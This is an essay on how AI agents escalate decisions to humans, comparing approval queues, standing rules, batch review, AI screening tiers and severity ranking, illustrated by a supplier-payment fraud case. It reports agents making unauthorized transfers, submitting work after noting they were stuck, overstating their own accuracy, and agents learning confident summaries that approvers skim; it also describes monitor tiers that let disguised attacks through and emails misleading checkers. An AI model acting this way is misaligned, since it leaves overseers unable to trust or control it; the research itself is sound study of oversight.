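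Waiting for a reviewer can itself cause a failure. AgentCore, Amazon's platform for long-running agents, regularly checks that each session is responding. If the agent's program blocks while it waits, it stops responding, and the platform ends the session after 15 minutes. AWS tells developers to run the wait in the background so the program can keep reporting that it is busy. A team that skipped this step could lose the payment session at about 02:25, before the finance manager's 30 minutes were up.

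Microsoft's *Approval Workflows*, a chapter of a programming tutorial, uses a queue. In its example, which is close to the payment case, a finance agent wants to transfer $5,000 to a vendor. The software creates a ticket with the agent's name, the action and the reason, marks it pending, and blocks the agent. A manager approves or denies the ticket through a dashboard, a Slack bot or another program, and the queue records who decided. For critical actions, a company can require several reviewers to agree. The ticket holds far less than Sato's request. The full reason in the example is "Agent wants to transfer $5,000 to vendor account".

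The tutorial's code is also fragile because it depends on the wording of a message. It marks an action for human review with a "deny" rule whose message contains the phrase "requires human approval". If someone rewrites the message and drops the phrase, the software blocks every transfer without sending any for review. That is safer than paying without approval, but as Microsoft points out, nobody would notice until a real transfer failed. Microsoft's remedy is to test the rules automatically.

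Sill's *Human in the loop*, documentation for a service that checks agents' payments, describes a queue from which only someone with the Owner or Admin role can release a transaction. Sill stores the transaction and lists it on a dashboard. An approved payment then goes through the same steps as any other. Sill makes no charge after a rejection or a timeout. An engineer who found the question at 02:15 could not release the $48,000 by mistake unless the company had given them one of those roles.

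*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) sets out a more ambitious design, in which one reasoning layer makes each decision and four others (network, identity, device and data) carry it out. Its "escalate" operation saves the agent's state, registers the question with a higher authority, and suspends the agent until a response arrives. Besides answering yes or no, the authority can reduce the agent's permissions, rewrite the proposed action, or undo earlier steps where that is possible. A finance manager could, for example, replace the new account number with the old one. The authority can be a person, a more privileged agent or another piece of software, so a company that wants human judgment must specify it.

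The two richer designs use the word "defer" differently. Tallam's "defer" waits for a condition, such as the end of a security check, and may turn into an escalation if the condition isn't met in time. Sato's "defer" gives a person more time. A team that borrows from both designs should use a different name for one of these actions.

Tallam also lists what the software must save when it stops an agent just before an action, including the full contents of the call, a checkpoint to return to, and a token that marks the call as unique. If the connection fails as the agent resumes a payment, the agent may send the instruction again, and the token lets the bank recognize the duplicate.

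Sato's and Tallam's range of answers may be less of an advantage over Amazon's and Microsoft's than it seems. A company limited to "yes" and "no" can get the same result as the constrained approval above by requiring the phone call as a separate step before approval. It would have to foresee the need for the call, but so would a company using Sato's protocol, which has to write the matching policy rule in advance. The richer answers help most when a condition applies to only some payments and a person has to choose which.

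### Weight, evidence and an empty rota

Sato's protocol is arguably heavy. Besides the ten triggers, it has ten special kinds of interaction, including one that estimates the approver's emotional state, and it relies on seven of Sato's other drafts. Paying suppliers requires very little of this. A small company would get most of the benefit from a hold that the agent can't lift, a short list of permitted answers, a check on who gives them, and a deadline that only an answer can stop. Amazon's and Microsoft's tools already support most of these.

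The text of the protocol is also unsettled. Its ten kinds of interaction came out of a single day's session on 30 June. Version 05 had placeholders in place of the request format, the answers and the timeout rules, which version 06 had to restore. Version 07 still refers to "five" types of answer in one place and six in another. It forbids the agent to see the list of people who may decide, yet permits a status query that shows whom the software has notified. One editorial note leaves open whether to restore a missing passage, calling the question "worth Tom's call". There is no agreed alternative either. *An Agent-Human Interaction Overlay for Task Protocols* (Okutomi, 2026) is another individual's draft, on how people and agents share tasks, and Okutomi describes it as intentionally incomplete. A company that builds on any of these formats now should expect to rewrite some of its work.

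Evidence that such a process leads to better decisions is harder to find. Tallam tested the core of the policy engine, which reaches its own decisions in a few microseconds, but left testing the full system with a live agent for later. Amazon's and Microsoft's guides show that software can pause and resume an agent, but they give no figures on how quickly people answer or how often they are right. The case for the second view therefore rests mostly on reasoning about what a question requires. That reasoning seems sound for the payment but is weaker for the half-moved customer records, a question the engineer on call can usually settle.

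The most serious objection is that a good request is useless if nobody is assigned to answer it. *When to Page the Human* (Bob, 2026), a post by an AI agent about running a cloud service in a trial mode, describes this problem. The agent recorded its escalations in a ledger, where they went unread until its human colleague, Erik, opened his laptop. That was acceptable while the service had no real customers, but it would not have been if a user had been unable to log in at 02:00. Microsoft also warns of requests that land in a queue nobody checks.

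Sato's protocol requires an ordered list of people but doesn't require them to be awake. The draft leaves their duties to a later document and lets each company choose how to reach them, so a company could use on-call. The paging tool could wake the finance manager, while the decision process keeps the question open and its deadline running after she acknowledges the page. The company would then need a finance rotation for the hours when waiting would do too much harm, and how willing finance staff are to join will depend on how often the agent wakes them.

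## The third view: interrupt people rarely

In the example of a constrained approval, the finance manager answered at 02:30, but the payment did not go out until 09:10, after a colleague had phoned the supplier. A week earlier, finance could have written a rule that the agent never pays into recently changed bank details until someone has logged a call to the supplier. The agent would then have held the payment, added it to the morning's list and carried on paying other suppliers. The supplier would have been paid at about the same time without anyone waking the manager.

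On the third view, most of an agent's questions are like this one. People should set limits in advance and review the agent's work in batches during working hours, and the agent should page them only for the few questions that remain. A company should set up this arrangement before it works on better ways of interrupting people.

One good reason to interrupt people rarely is that a page reaches one tired person, who has only a few minutes and the agent's account of the facts. The people who write a rule can take a week, consult the fraud team, and apply the result to every later payment. More agents also raise more questions, without adding people who can answer them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that approval of each action is "already showing strain". It cites Microsoft's argument, in a US government consultation, that only higher-impact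 or uncertain actions should go to reviewers. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) adds that frequent or hurried requests can make the reviews themselves worse. Google DeepMind also expects attacks that deliberately wear approvers down. For example, a fraudster might send thirty harmless changes of address before the change of bank details.

### Why overseers may get worse at the job

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes in detail how approval fails. It is a position paper that draws on other people's research and reports no new experiment.

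People who hold this view begin with how developers design agents. A user trying to finish a task must also approve the agent's actions, check its accuracy and foresee the consequences. The agent produces plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than anyone can read them. To judge a single request properly, the user has to know the agent's goal, what it has already done and what could go wrong next, and current interfaces give little help with this. So people take shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do. People are also more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view.

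The problem gets worse with long use. Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation*, which Bird applied to outages, to the people who approve agents' actions. Overseers who no longer do the work themselves lose the skill they need to judge it, and the loss matters most in the rare cases where they have to step in. The paper's phrase for this is "oversight degrades the overseer". Training can reinforce the effect. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, agents will learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

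The evidence for lasting damage is weaker than the evidence for bad design. Much of it comes from other settings, such as writing essays with a chatbot, or from developers' accounts of their own boredom. The paper describes the evidence on agents as emerging. A company doesn't need to accept all of this evidence to see the problem with asking one finance manager to approve payments all night.

The table applies some of the paper's proposals to the finance team.

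| Proposal | Kind | In the finance team |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-commitment | Design | The manager records her own decision before she sees the agent's recommendation |
| Reasoning probes | Design | Before a large payment, the software asks what evidence would change her mind |
| Bounded autonomy | Design | The agent pays small, familiar invoices without asking |
| Batch review | Design | The agent finishes a set of related payments and shows them together, with the changes marked |
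| Canaries | Design | The team plants a known error, and a manager who misses it takes a break, changes task or retrains |
| Skill maintenance | Organisational | Staff regularly check invoices without AI |
| Breaks, rotations and shifts | Organisational | Several people share long or high-stakes reviews |
| Role separation and incentives | Organisational | The approver gains nothing from a payment going through and has no output target |

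Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that canaries and similar monitoring are a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the data to judge performance.

They only partly support the third view. Bounded autonomy and batch review reduce interruptions, but pre-commitment and reasoning probes slow each remaining decision, and shifts need more staff. They want overseers to have better support and never propose reducing their number. They also argue that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output alone, so some supervision has to happen while the agent works. That counts against any version of the third view that relies only on checking results afterwards.

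### Limits that replace a question

An agent does not need to ask about an action that the company has forbidden outright. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) sets out such limits for agents that manage servers. The rules depend on the action and on whether the agent would take it in development, in staging (a rehearsal copy of the service), or in production (the version customers use).

| Action | Development | Staging | Production |
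|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Change | Automatic | Notification | Approval |
| Delete | Approval | Approval | Forbidden |

Only three of the nine combinations produce a request for approval. The drawback of the ban is that when something in production needs deleting, a person has to do it.

The same design limits each agent's spending, tool calls and number of changes in a given period. If the agent repeatedly fails to fix the same thing, or keeps proposing actions that the rules forbid, a "circuit breaker" stops it and hands the problem to a person. That person gets one page instead of a series of small questions, and gets it when there is some evidence that the agent is in trouble.

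Budgets need to cover totals as well as single actions. Suppose the company lets its agent pay invoices under $5,000 without asking. A fraudster who knows this could send ten invoices for $4,800 each and collect $48,000. With a nightly ceiling of $20,000, the agent would have to stop after four, though the company would still lose $19,200. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes six ceilings for each session, including one on irreversible effects and one on the cumulative damage the agent's actions could do. The agent can't raise them, and if it passes work to another agent, that agent's ceilings can't be higher than its own.

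### Standing approvals

A standing approval lets a person say yes once to a kind of action that will recur. AWS calls these "persistent trust grants" and considers them useful for routine work if each one covers a specific command, resource or pattern of input values. For example, the finance manager could approve Supplier A's monthly invoice, up to $50,000, into the account ending 4471. If the bank details change, the payment no longer matches the approval and the agent has to stop.

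If she had approved "invoices from existing suppliers", the agent would have sent the $48,000 to the new account at 02:10. AWS advises against such wildcard grants because they effectively remove human oversight from a whole class of actions. It also says that people should be able to audit and revoke every grant, and that higher-risk actions should either be excluded from standing approval or need fresh confirmation at set intervals. AWS counts financial transactions as higher-risk, so even the narrow approval for Supplier A would need regular renewal.

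Users can't always revoke a permission they have given an agent. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems plus five commercial agents, finds that most of the commercial agents let users change earlier permissions but few of the research systems do.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. This matters if a company has its software propose standing approvals, for example by offering to stop asking after a manager has approved forty similar payments. If the manager approved them out of fatigue, the standing approval would make that habit company policy.

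### An experiment with rules written in advance

The best evidence against the third view comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), which compared three ways of controlling an agent. The 113 participants had no professional software background. One group approved or refused every action, a second had a model review the actions, and a third wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Everyone supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

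The standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 but gave the weakest protection. The group that wrote rules blocked a smaller share of the seven unwanted actions, 20 percentage points below the group that judged every action and 14.5 points below the automated review. Using rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they mostly postponed their decisions. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, participants approved 133 when asked, and rules allowed the other 15. Supporters of the third view can fairly say that this barely tested firm rules, since there were so few. But participants could have decided in advance and mostly didn't, and a company can't assume that its managers will do better.

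The experiment also differs from the payment case in ways that might make standing rules work better for a finance team. The team handles the same kinds of payment every week and can revise a bad rule, while Yan's participants judged two examples per category before starting. They also had a light load of eighteen requests, whereas *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes a reviewer who gets five hundred a day. Because Yan's three designs differed in several respects, the results don't show why the group with rules approved so much.

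### Reviewing work in batches

TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an opinion piece by a technology executive at the networking company Extreme Networks, argues that people should spend their time reviewing outcomes because approving every action becomes a ritual. In its opening scenario, an agent finds a faulty network policy at 2 a.m., checks that its fix is within set limits, and applies it. In the morning, a person reads a summary of all the changes, with links to the logs and the agent's reasoning, and confirms that the problem is solved.

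The piece also describes this approach failing at another organisation, where an agent fixes the same fault at 4 a.m. but makes three other changes on the way, all broader than intended. Its limits don't require it to flag them, so the morning reviewer sees a working network and moves on. Both scenarios are hypothetical, but they suggest that the value of a morning review depends on the limits that decide what appears in it.

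Reviewers can also miss errors in the records they check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checked the recorded steps of an agent that operates a computer. With the usual display, a long list of steps and summaries, participants missed small but important errors. The researchers then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. This is a concern for a company that relies on morning reviews, because its reviewers could become more confident without catching more errors.

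Because a bank transfer is harder to undo than a network change, the agent should prepare risky payments overnight and release them only after the review. Finance could look at forty prepared payments together, with every new account and unusual amount marked. They would probably spot the changed bank details more easily than a manager who sees one request on her phone, but this delays the payments until morning.

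### Using other AI systems to screen questions

A company can also have other AI systems check an agent's actions, so that people review only what the checkers can't settle. AWS warns against relying on a language model for these checks if it reads the same material as the agent, since a fraudster's email could mislead both. It wants companies to use fixed rules for the final decision on how risky an action is.

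*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a four-tier design. Fixed rules deal with the clear cases. Next, pattern-matching rules and a small trained classifier look for signs of an attack. A separate language model then judges the cases still in doubt, and sees only the proposed action and its contents, not the agent's conversation. Anything left goes to a person, and by default the software refuses the action if nobody replies within 300 seconds.

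To test this, Fokou assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent and fed 280 harmful actions directly into the checks. The fixed rules stopped 43, the classifier tier 163, the language model 73, and the human tier only one. That total of 280 matches only the strictest setting, which also blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. The default setting blocked none of the 50 but let through three attacks that looked harmless, such as deleting a file from a temporary folder. The supplier payment is a similar problem, because a transfer that matches an invoice looks ordinary if the checker has no record that the bank details changed.

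Fokou tested the human tier with 12 ambiguous cases, including database changes and sensitive messages. Apparently, five came from the 280 attacks and seven were legitimate requests. Four cases reached the human tier, where a script supplied the correct answer. Earlier tiers handled the other eight, and Fokou considers that correct, although at least three of the eight must have been legitimate requests.

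In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) use AI agents to review medical cases before a clinician does. The agents play roles such as nurse, physician and specialist, in up to three tiers. Each agent rates the risk, gives its confidence and reasons, and recommends whether to escalate the case. The next tier can refuse a case and send it back with comments. The system outscored the methods it was compared with on four of five safety benchmarks. Removing the lowest tier reduced performance the most, and using the strongest models only there worked almost as well as using them in every tier. A company that screens agents' questions might therefore want its best model at the first stage, where most questions are settled.

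The system tended to ask for a human when its agents were confident and rated the risk as high or critical, so it wasn't just passing on the cases its agents were unsure about. That is encouraging for the payment, where an agent should ask even if it is fairly sure the supplier is genuine.

Six doctors also worked through 20 triage scenarios, making their own decision before reviewing the system's, as Mitchell and colleagues would recommend. The system alone was right in 8 cases (40%). With the doctors' feedback it was right in 12 (60%), and the feedback never made a right answer wrong. The doctors alone averaged 51.8%, so the combination did better than either, though it gained only four cases over the system alone. The doctors agreed moderately on whether a case had needed human oversight, but hardly at all on how confident they were that the system had dealt with the safety risks.

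Neither study shows how real people on call would perform. Fokou used a script in place of a human, and the doctors were taking part in a study, not answering a page at night. Neither study measured how long a person takes to respond, or what happens when the person lacks the authority to decide. The rate of one case in 280 was measured on deliberate attacks, so it can't be used to predict how many honest questions an accounts-payable agent would still have after screening. Anyone asleep would also struggle to meet Fokou's 300-second limit.

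### A choice that no rule foresaw

The third view is hardest to defend when a choice is both new and irreversible. Suppose that at 02:10 the agent reads an email from the liquidator of a bankrupt supplier. The liquidator will release the parts the company ordered if the company gives up its claim to a $60,000 deposit. The offer ends at 06:00, after which the parts go to auction. The agent could accept by replying. No spending limit applies, because no money would leave the company's account, and the finance team didn't consider liquidators when it wrote the rules.

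Supporters reply that the rules don't have to foresee the case if they list what the agent may do and stop everything else. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) calls the permitted area a "delegation envelope". An action is inside it only if it passes four tests, on its meaning, the evidence for it, the procedure and the institution's rules. The agent has to ask at the boundary, and escalate or do nothing outside it. The more severe the action, the more certain the software must be that it passes. For example, a company might accept 95% certainty for moving a payment date and require 99.9% for giving up a legal claim.

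*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) adds that an agent's authority should shrink as the evidence gets thinner, and that accountable people should record in advance which decisions they will never delegate. Finance could include "giving up a legal claim" without foreseeing this particular email. Fokou likewise wants a person to approve irreversible actions that affect outside parties. The liquidator's offer is then one of the few questions that justify paging a manager, and the manager who gets it hasn't already answered thirty others that night.

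This is a good reply, but it depends on the software recognising the offer. Accepting takes one email, which the agent could send under a standing approval for "replies to suppliers". The default for unmatched actions also matters. The company would be protected here only if the software asks the user when no rule applies, as the working software that Yan built does. In Yan's simulation, actions outside the four categories ran automatically.

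Stopping the agent also doesn't remove the need for an answer, because the company loses the parts if nobody answers by 06:00. The company still needs a decision process for the remaining questions and someone on call with the authority to answer them. That person may see only two such questions a year, so the company would have to rehearse them.

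## How to rank a question when nothing is broken

When a GitLab customer's server becomes unusable, the engineer can give the incident Severity 1 because the damage has already happened and anyone can check it. With outage scales, an engineer generally counts the users affected or the services down, then looks up the level. At 02:10 the supplier payment hasn't harmed anyone yet, and it could cost the company $48,000 or nothing, depending on how someone answers the agent's question.

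ESCALATE.md's template doesn't rank questions, but a company needs a ranking to decide which ones may wake a manager. Severity levels can still work when nothing is broken if they describe what a wrong answer could cause. Much of this is as easy to look up as an error count, because the company has records of the payment's amount and the age of the bank details. But someone has to estimate how likely fraud is, and most of the disagreement over ranking is about who should do it.

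### The impact-and-urgency matrix

IT service management, the discipline of running a company's computer support, has long ranked problems by urgency and by *impact*, which is how much of the business a problem affects. Staff rate each as high, medium or low and read the priority from a grid. In a common version, 1 is the most pressing:

| | High urgency | Medium urgency | Low urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
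| High impact | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium impact | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low impact | 3 | 4 | 5 |

If the payroll system fails on the morning of payday, both ratings are high and the priority is 1. If it fails the day after payday, just as many employees depend on it, but the next run is weeks away, so the priority drops to 3.

A problem with low impact and high urgency also gets a 3. This does little harm at a help desk, where the same technicians handle both kinds in turn. But a company that ranked agents' questions this way would give a 3 both to a contract that the board must approve next month and to a courier discount that lapses in ten minutes. The contract needs a director but can wait for weeks, while almost anyone could answer the question about the discount, as long as they did so quickly.

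For decisions, a company can keep the two scales but should not merge them into one number. It has to replace impact, which describes harm already done, with estimates of how much harm a wrong answer could do and whether the company could undo that harm. Together, these estimates give the severity. Urgency is the time left before the company can no longer choose, for example because an offer lapses.

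### Four levels and a separate deadline

The table shows one way to do this. Here "large" means more than $10,000, any risk of injury, or the loss of a legal claim, though each company would set its own limits. Every level has one question that can wait and one that can't.

| Severity | Possible harm | Can the company undo it? | Can wait | Can't wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large | No | Pay $48,000 into a supplier's new bank account? Finance opens at 09:00 | Accept the liquidator's offer and give up a $60,000 claim? The offer ends at 06:00 |
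| 2 | Large | Yes | Which of two price lists should the website use from next month? | Finish moving the customer records, or move them back? Nobody can use them until someone chooses |
| 3 | Small | No | What should an apology to one customer say? | Book a courier at a $40 discount, with no refunds? The price lapses in ten minutes |
| 4 | Small | Yes | Which folder should old invoices go in? | Which of two meeting rooms should the agent keep? Both bookings lapse in ten minutes |

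The supplier payment is Severity 1 because the amount is large and the bank may not get it back. It isn't urgent, though, because waiting from 02:10 until 09:00 costs only about $3,400 and leaves the company with the same choice. The question belongs at the top of finance's morning list, and a rule that paged someone for every Severity 1 question would wake the manager unnecessarily. The courier discount is urgent because it expires in ten minutes, but saving $40 isn't worth waking anyone, so the agent should follow a rule that someone wrote beforehand.

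The company can undo a mistake only if somebody notices it in time. A wrong price list is easy to replace on the first day, but after a month of sales at the wrong price it belongs in the row above. The deadline also has to leave time to answer the question. If a lawyer needs an hour to read the liquidator's terms, the question has to reach them by 05:00.

Keeping the scales apart also avoids Gas Town's problem with unacknowledged design questions, because silence brings the deadline closer without raising the severity.

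Keeping two scales also helps protect against fraud. Fraudsters often invent deadlines, such as a threat to stop deliveries unless the money arrives within the hour. If a single score combined the two scales, a false deadline could move the payment above every other question and put it in front of a tired engineer. With separate scales, someone may look at the question sooner because of an unverified deadline, but the payment stays at Severity 1 and still needs a person with authority and a phone call to the supplier.

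### How far to trust the agent's own confidence

The table leaves out how likely the harm is. If an agent is right about changed bank details 99 times in 100, its question is arguably less serious than the same question from an agent that is right 60 times in 100. *Act or Escalate* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) gives a rule that accounts for this. If asking a person costs *a* and a wrong action costs *w*, an agent whose confidence is accurate should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − *a*/*w*. For the payment, the delay from asking costs about $3,400 and a mistake costs $48,000, so the agent should ask unless it is at least 93% sure.

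The rule fails if the agent's confidence is wrong. An agent that is right 60% of the time but believes it is right 95% of the time would pay without asking. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest cancelled a hotel booking. Each model then chose between acting on its prediction and passing the case to a person. In 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition, the model overestimated its own accuracy.

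The models also differed widely in how accurate their predictions had to be before they acted. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to ask when its predictions were right 53% of the time, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, reached that point at 91%. A company that swapped one for the other could get far more or far fewer questions from its agent without changing its rules. Telling GPT-5-mini how serious a mistake would be, and letting it reason for longer, raised its share of correct choices from 64.7% to 87.1%. A model trained to reason through the consequences scored almost 100%, but only when the prompt included the accuracy of the prediction, which nobody can give the payment agent for one supplier's email. Without that figure, the model made one up and its score fell to about 84%.

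Confidence is no more reliable on longer work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of each model then inspected the finished code and estimated the chance that it worked.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
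| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates were too high, but subtracting 40 points would not have made them useful, because they hardly separated good work from bad. Given one task that succeeded and one that failed, the reviewing copy rated the success higher between 51% and 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Copies that saw only the task, before any work had begun, did slightly better (53% to 64%), though with 100 tasks the difference could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. Asking the reviewer to hunt for bugs reduced the share of failed tasks that it rated at 70% or higher from 72% to 45%.

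Training may eventually make confidence more useful. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure* (2026) rewarded a small model for confidence that matched its results. The model's confidence became a usable early sign of failure in two text-based environments, but results on a simulated shopping site were inconclusive. The model mostly learned which tasks it tends to fail, not which attempts at a task would fail. An accounts-payable agent with the same training might learn that changed bank details often cause trouble but still be unable to tell a fraudster from an honest supplier. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) estimates confidence from the record of the agent's whole run instead of asking the agent. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) works out, mostly in simulation, when an agent should hand over to a stronger model, and finds that the method depends heavily on how accurate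 the confidence is.

For now, a company has good reason to leave the agent's confidence score out of the severity level, but it can still show the score to the person who answers.

### Whether agents ask at the right times

A question can be ranked only if the agent asks it. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents fail to ask. They withheld three to five necessary facts from each of 300 programming and database tasks. For example, a database task might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" in a motor race without defining "quick". The agent could put questions to a simulated colleague, who answered only if the question was about one of the hidden facts. The table gives the share of hidden facts that each model failed to ask about, and the share of its questions that were not about any hidden fact.

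| Model | Database: facts missed | Database: irrelevant questions | Programming: facts missed | Programming: irrelevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 44.7% | 76.5% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.3% | 45.7% | 73.0% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 64.4% | 63.8% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.8% | 45.7% | 65.4% | 73.7% |

Even the best result misses more than a third of the facts, and in most rows about half the questions are wasted. The simulated colleague was strict, so a human might have found some of the "irrelevant" questions reasonable. But the missed facts mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 91% of the database tasks with full information and fewer than 40% when it had to decide what to ask.

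The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing, while Claude often did. In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude wrote that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. For a model like this, a company could use software to scan the agent's reasoning for signs of doubt and open a request automatically. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model with a reward for each useful question and a penalty for each useless one. That model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database work also improved its questions about programming.

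Some questions arise from conflicting facts rather than missing ones, and the payment agent has to recognize such a conflict. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 17 models with 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, which makes it right to act in the first and wrong to act in the second. In the second task, the agent passes if it refuses or asks for clarification. On average, the models handled 59.1% of the second kind correctly and 80.6% of the first, where some of the failures were due to the difficulty of the task. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs.

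Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight categories, and the models got both halves right in 28% of pairs. The models were no more careful with tasks that would change something than with tasks that only required a report. When the warning sign appeared partway through a task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had read it. Two models made unauthorized $500 transfers after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. Three tried to send $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

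Newer models are now in use, and some may do better. But Liu and colleagues found that models that get better at finishing tasks don't necessarily get better at stopping. Recent Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping than their predecessors, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at finishing tasks but worse at stopping. Neither benchmark had the agents say how serious or urgent a question was, so their ability to rank questions remains largely untested. Agents have done poorly enough at noticing questions that a company shouldn't rely on them for both noticing and ranking.

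### Fixed rules and the cases they miss

AWS recommends that fixed rules assign the level, because a hostile message could lead a language model to mark a request as low-risk. For example, a fraudster might claim by email that finance has already verified the new account, but this would not affect a rule that compares the account number with last month's. AWS allows a model's assessment as an extra input, as long as fixed rules check it afterwards.

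The rules are based on both the action and the circumstances of the request, such as its time, its source, how often similar requests arrive and any recent anomalies. As a starting point, agents may read data freely, low-risk changes need one reviewer's approval, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter checks. Those checks can mean several reviewers, or confirmation through a separate channel, such as a phone call to the supplier.

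These tiers set how strict the review should be, but not how soon it must happen. They also put a $20 refund in the same group as the $48,000 payment unless the company adds a dollar threshold. A company could fix both problems by writing the table above as rules, since its records contain the amount, the age of the bank details and any contractual deadline.

Fixed rules can still miss a danger that nobody foresaw. A rule that sorts by type of action would probably rank the reply to the liquidator as a routine email, because the $60,000 claim appears only in the text of the message. A model that read the message would probably notice the claim.

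Fixed rules can be combined with a separate model if the rules set a minimum severity level and the model may raise it but never lower it. At worst, a fraudster's email could then cause a needless page. The model might still raise the level of too many questions.

### Rules and an agent compared on patients' readings

The best direct comparison of the two methods comes from medicine. Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026), in *From Days to Minutes*, tested Sentinel, an agent that ranks the blood pressure, oxygen and weight readings that chronically ill patients take at home. A reading resembles a decision request in one respect, because usually nothing has gone wrong yet and the question is what might. Sentinel runs on Claude Opus 4.6 and can look up a patient's medicines, diagnoses and recent hospital stays before it chooses one of four levels:

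| Level | Response time |
|---|---|
| Emergency | Contact the patient within 60 minutes |
| Urgent | Within 24 hours |
| Monitor | Review within 14 days |
| Not an issue | None |

The levels are defined by how soon someone must act, so they combine severity and urgency. That is reasonable for a deteriorating patient, whose danger usually grows with time. It wouldn't suit the supplier payment, which is serious but can wait.

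The test covered 500 readings from 340 patients over a single day. It ran offline on historical data and affected nobody's care. Three clinicians from a panel of three physicians and three nurse practitioners rated each reading, and at least two of the three agreed on 467 readings. Sentinel's level matched the majority's for 69.4% of these, was higher for 22.5%, and was lower for 8.1%.

Kim and colleagues also ran two sets of rules on the same readings, one that used fixed limits and one that compared each reading with the patient's last 30 days. The majority had rated 104 readings as emergencies or urgent and 363 as less urgent.

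| Method | Serious readings caught, of 104 | False alarms, of 363 | Exact level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | 92 | 52 | 69.4% |
| Fixed limits | 102 | 148 | 53.5% |
| Patient's own 30-day pattern | 19 | 22 | 50.1% |

The fixed limits missed only two serious readings, while Sentinel missed twelve, but they raised almost three times as many false alarms. Cautious rules can therefore catch nearly everything if people can tolerate the false alarms. The rules based on each patient's own pattern did badly because they treated consistently dangerous readings as normal. A payment rule that looks only for unusual behavior could fail in the same way with a supplier whose bank details change every few months.

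Sentinel caught 23 of the 24 emergencies, but it declared 56, and the majority had ranked more than half of those readings lower. Two physicians reviewed the 17 cases in which Sentinel had gone furthest above the majority, and eventually agreed that none was a plain false alarm. But they could see Sentinel's reasoning while they judged, which may have swayed them. All of the researchers work for AnsibleHealth, the company that runs Sentinel, and nobody checked what later happened to the patients. No patient was trying to deceive the agent, so the results don't address Amazon's worry about hostile messages.

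### How consistently people rank

The clinicians were an inconsistent standard. Pairs of clinicians chose the same level for 59.7% of the readings they shared, slightly less often than they agreed with Sentinel (62.1%). When they rated some of their readings a second time, they repeated their first answer 75.8% of the time on average, and one physician did so only 55% of the time. Sentinel gave the same level on all five attempts for 83 of 100 readings. One clinician called 0.8% of readings emergencies and another called 16%. If people on call rank the questions, a question's level might therefore depend on who is on duty.

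Emergency departments seem to have done better with the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale that nearly all American hospitals use. A nurse first asks whether the patient needs life-saving treatment immediately (level 1), and then whether the patient is at high risk of getting worse (level 2). For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource the patient will need, such as blood tests, X-rays or stitches. Patients who need several kinds are level 3, those who need one are level 4, and those who need none are level 5. Studies in several countries have generally found that nurses apply the index consistently.

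The comparison with Sentinel's clinicians is loose, because a nurse can see and question the patient, and the index is meant for nurses with at least a year's emergency experience and special training. But the index's design probably helps, because two nurses are more likely to agree on whether a patient needs an X-ray than on how worrying the patient is. A company can likewise define its levels with facts people can look up, such as "more than $10,000" and "bank details less than 30 days old", instead of words like "high risk".

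Counting the resources needed to answer a question could also help rank decision requests that aren't dangerous. Anyone with authority and a spare minute can answer a question that needs only a yes, but work should start earlier on one that needs a phone call, a contract and a lawyer, even if little money is involved.

### A test between ranking methods

A method can rank questions consistently and still rank them badly, as a rule that put every payment lowest would. To compare methods, a company could collect several hundred past questions, along with cases where its agent should have asked but didn't. Each case would include only the facts available at the time. Fixed rules, a model, the two combined, and the people on call would each rank the full set. People with authority over the decisions would also rank it, without seeing the other answers, and the company would record what eventually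 happened, such as whether the new bank account was genuine.

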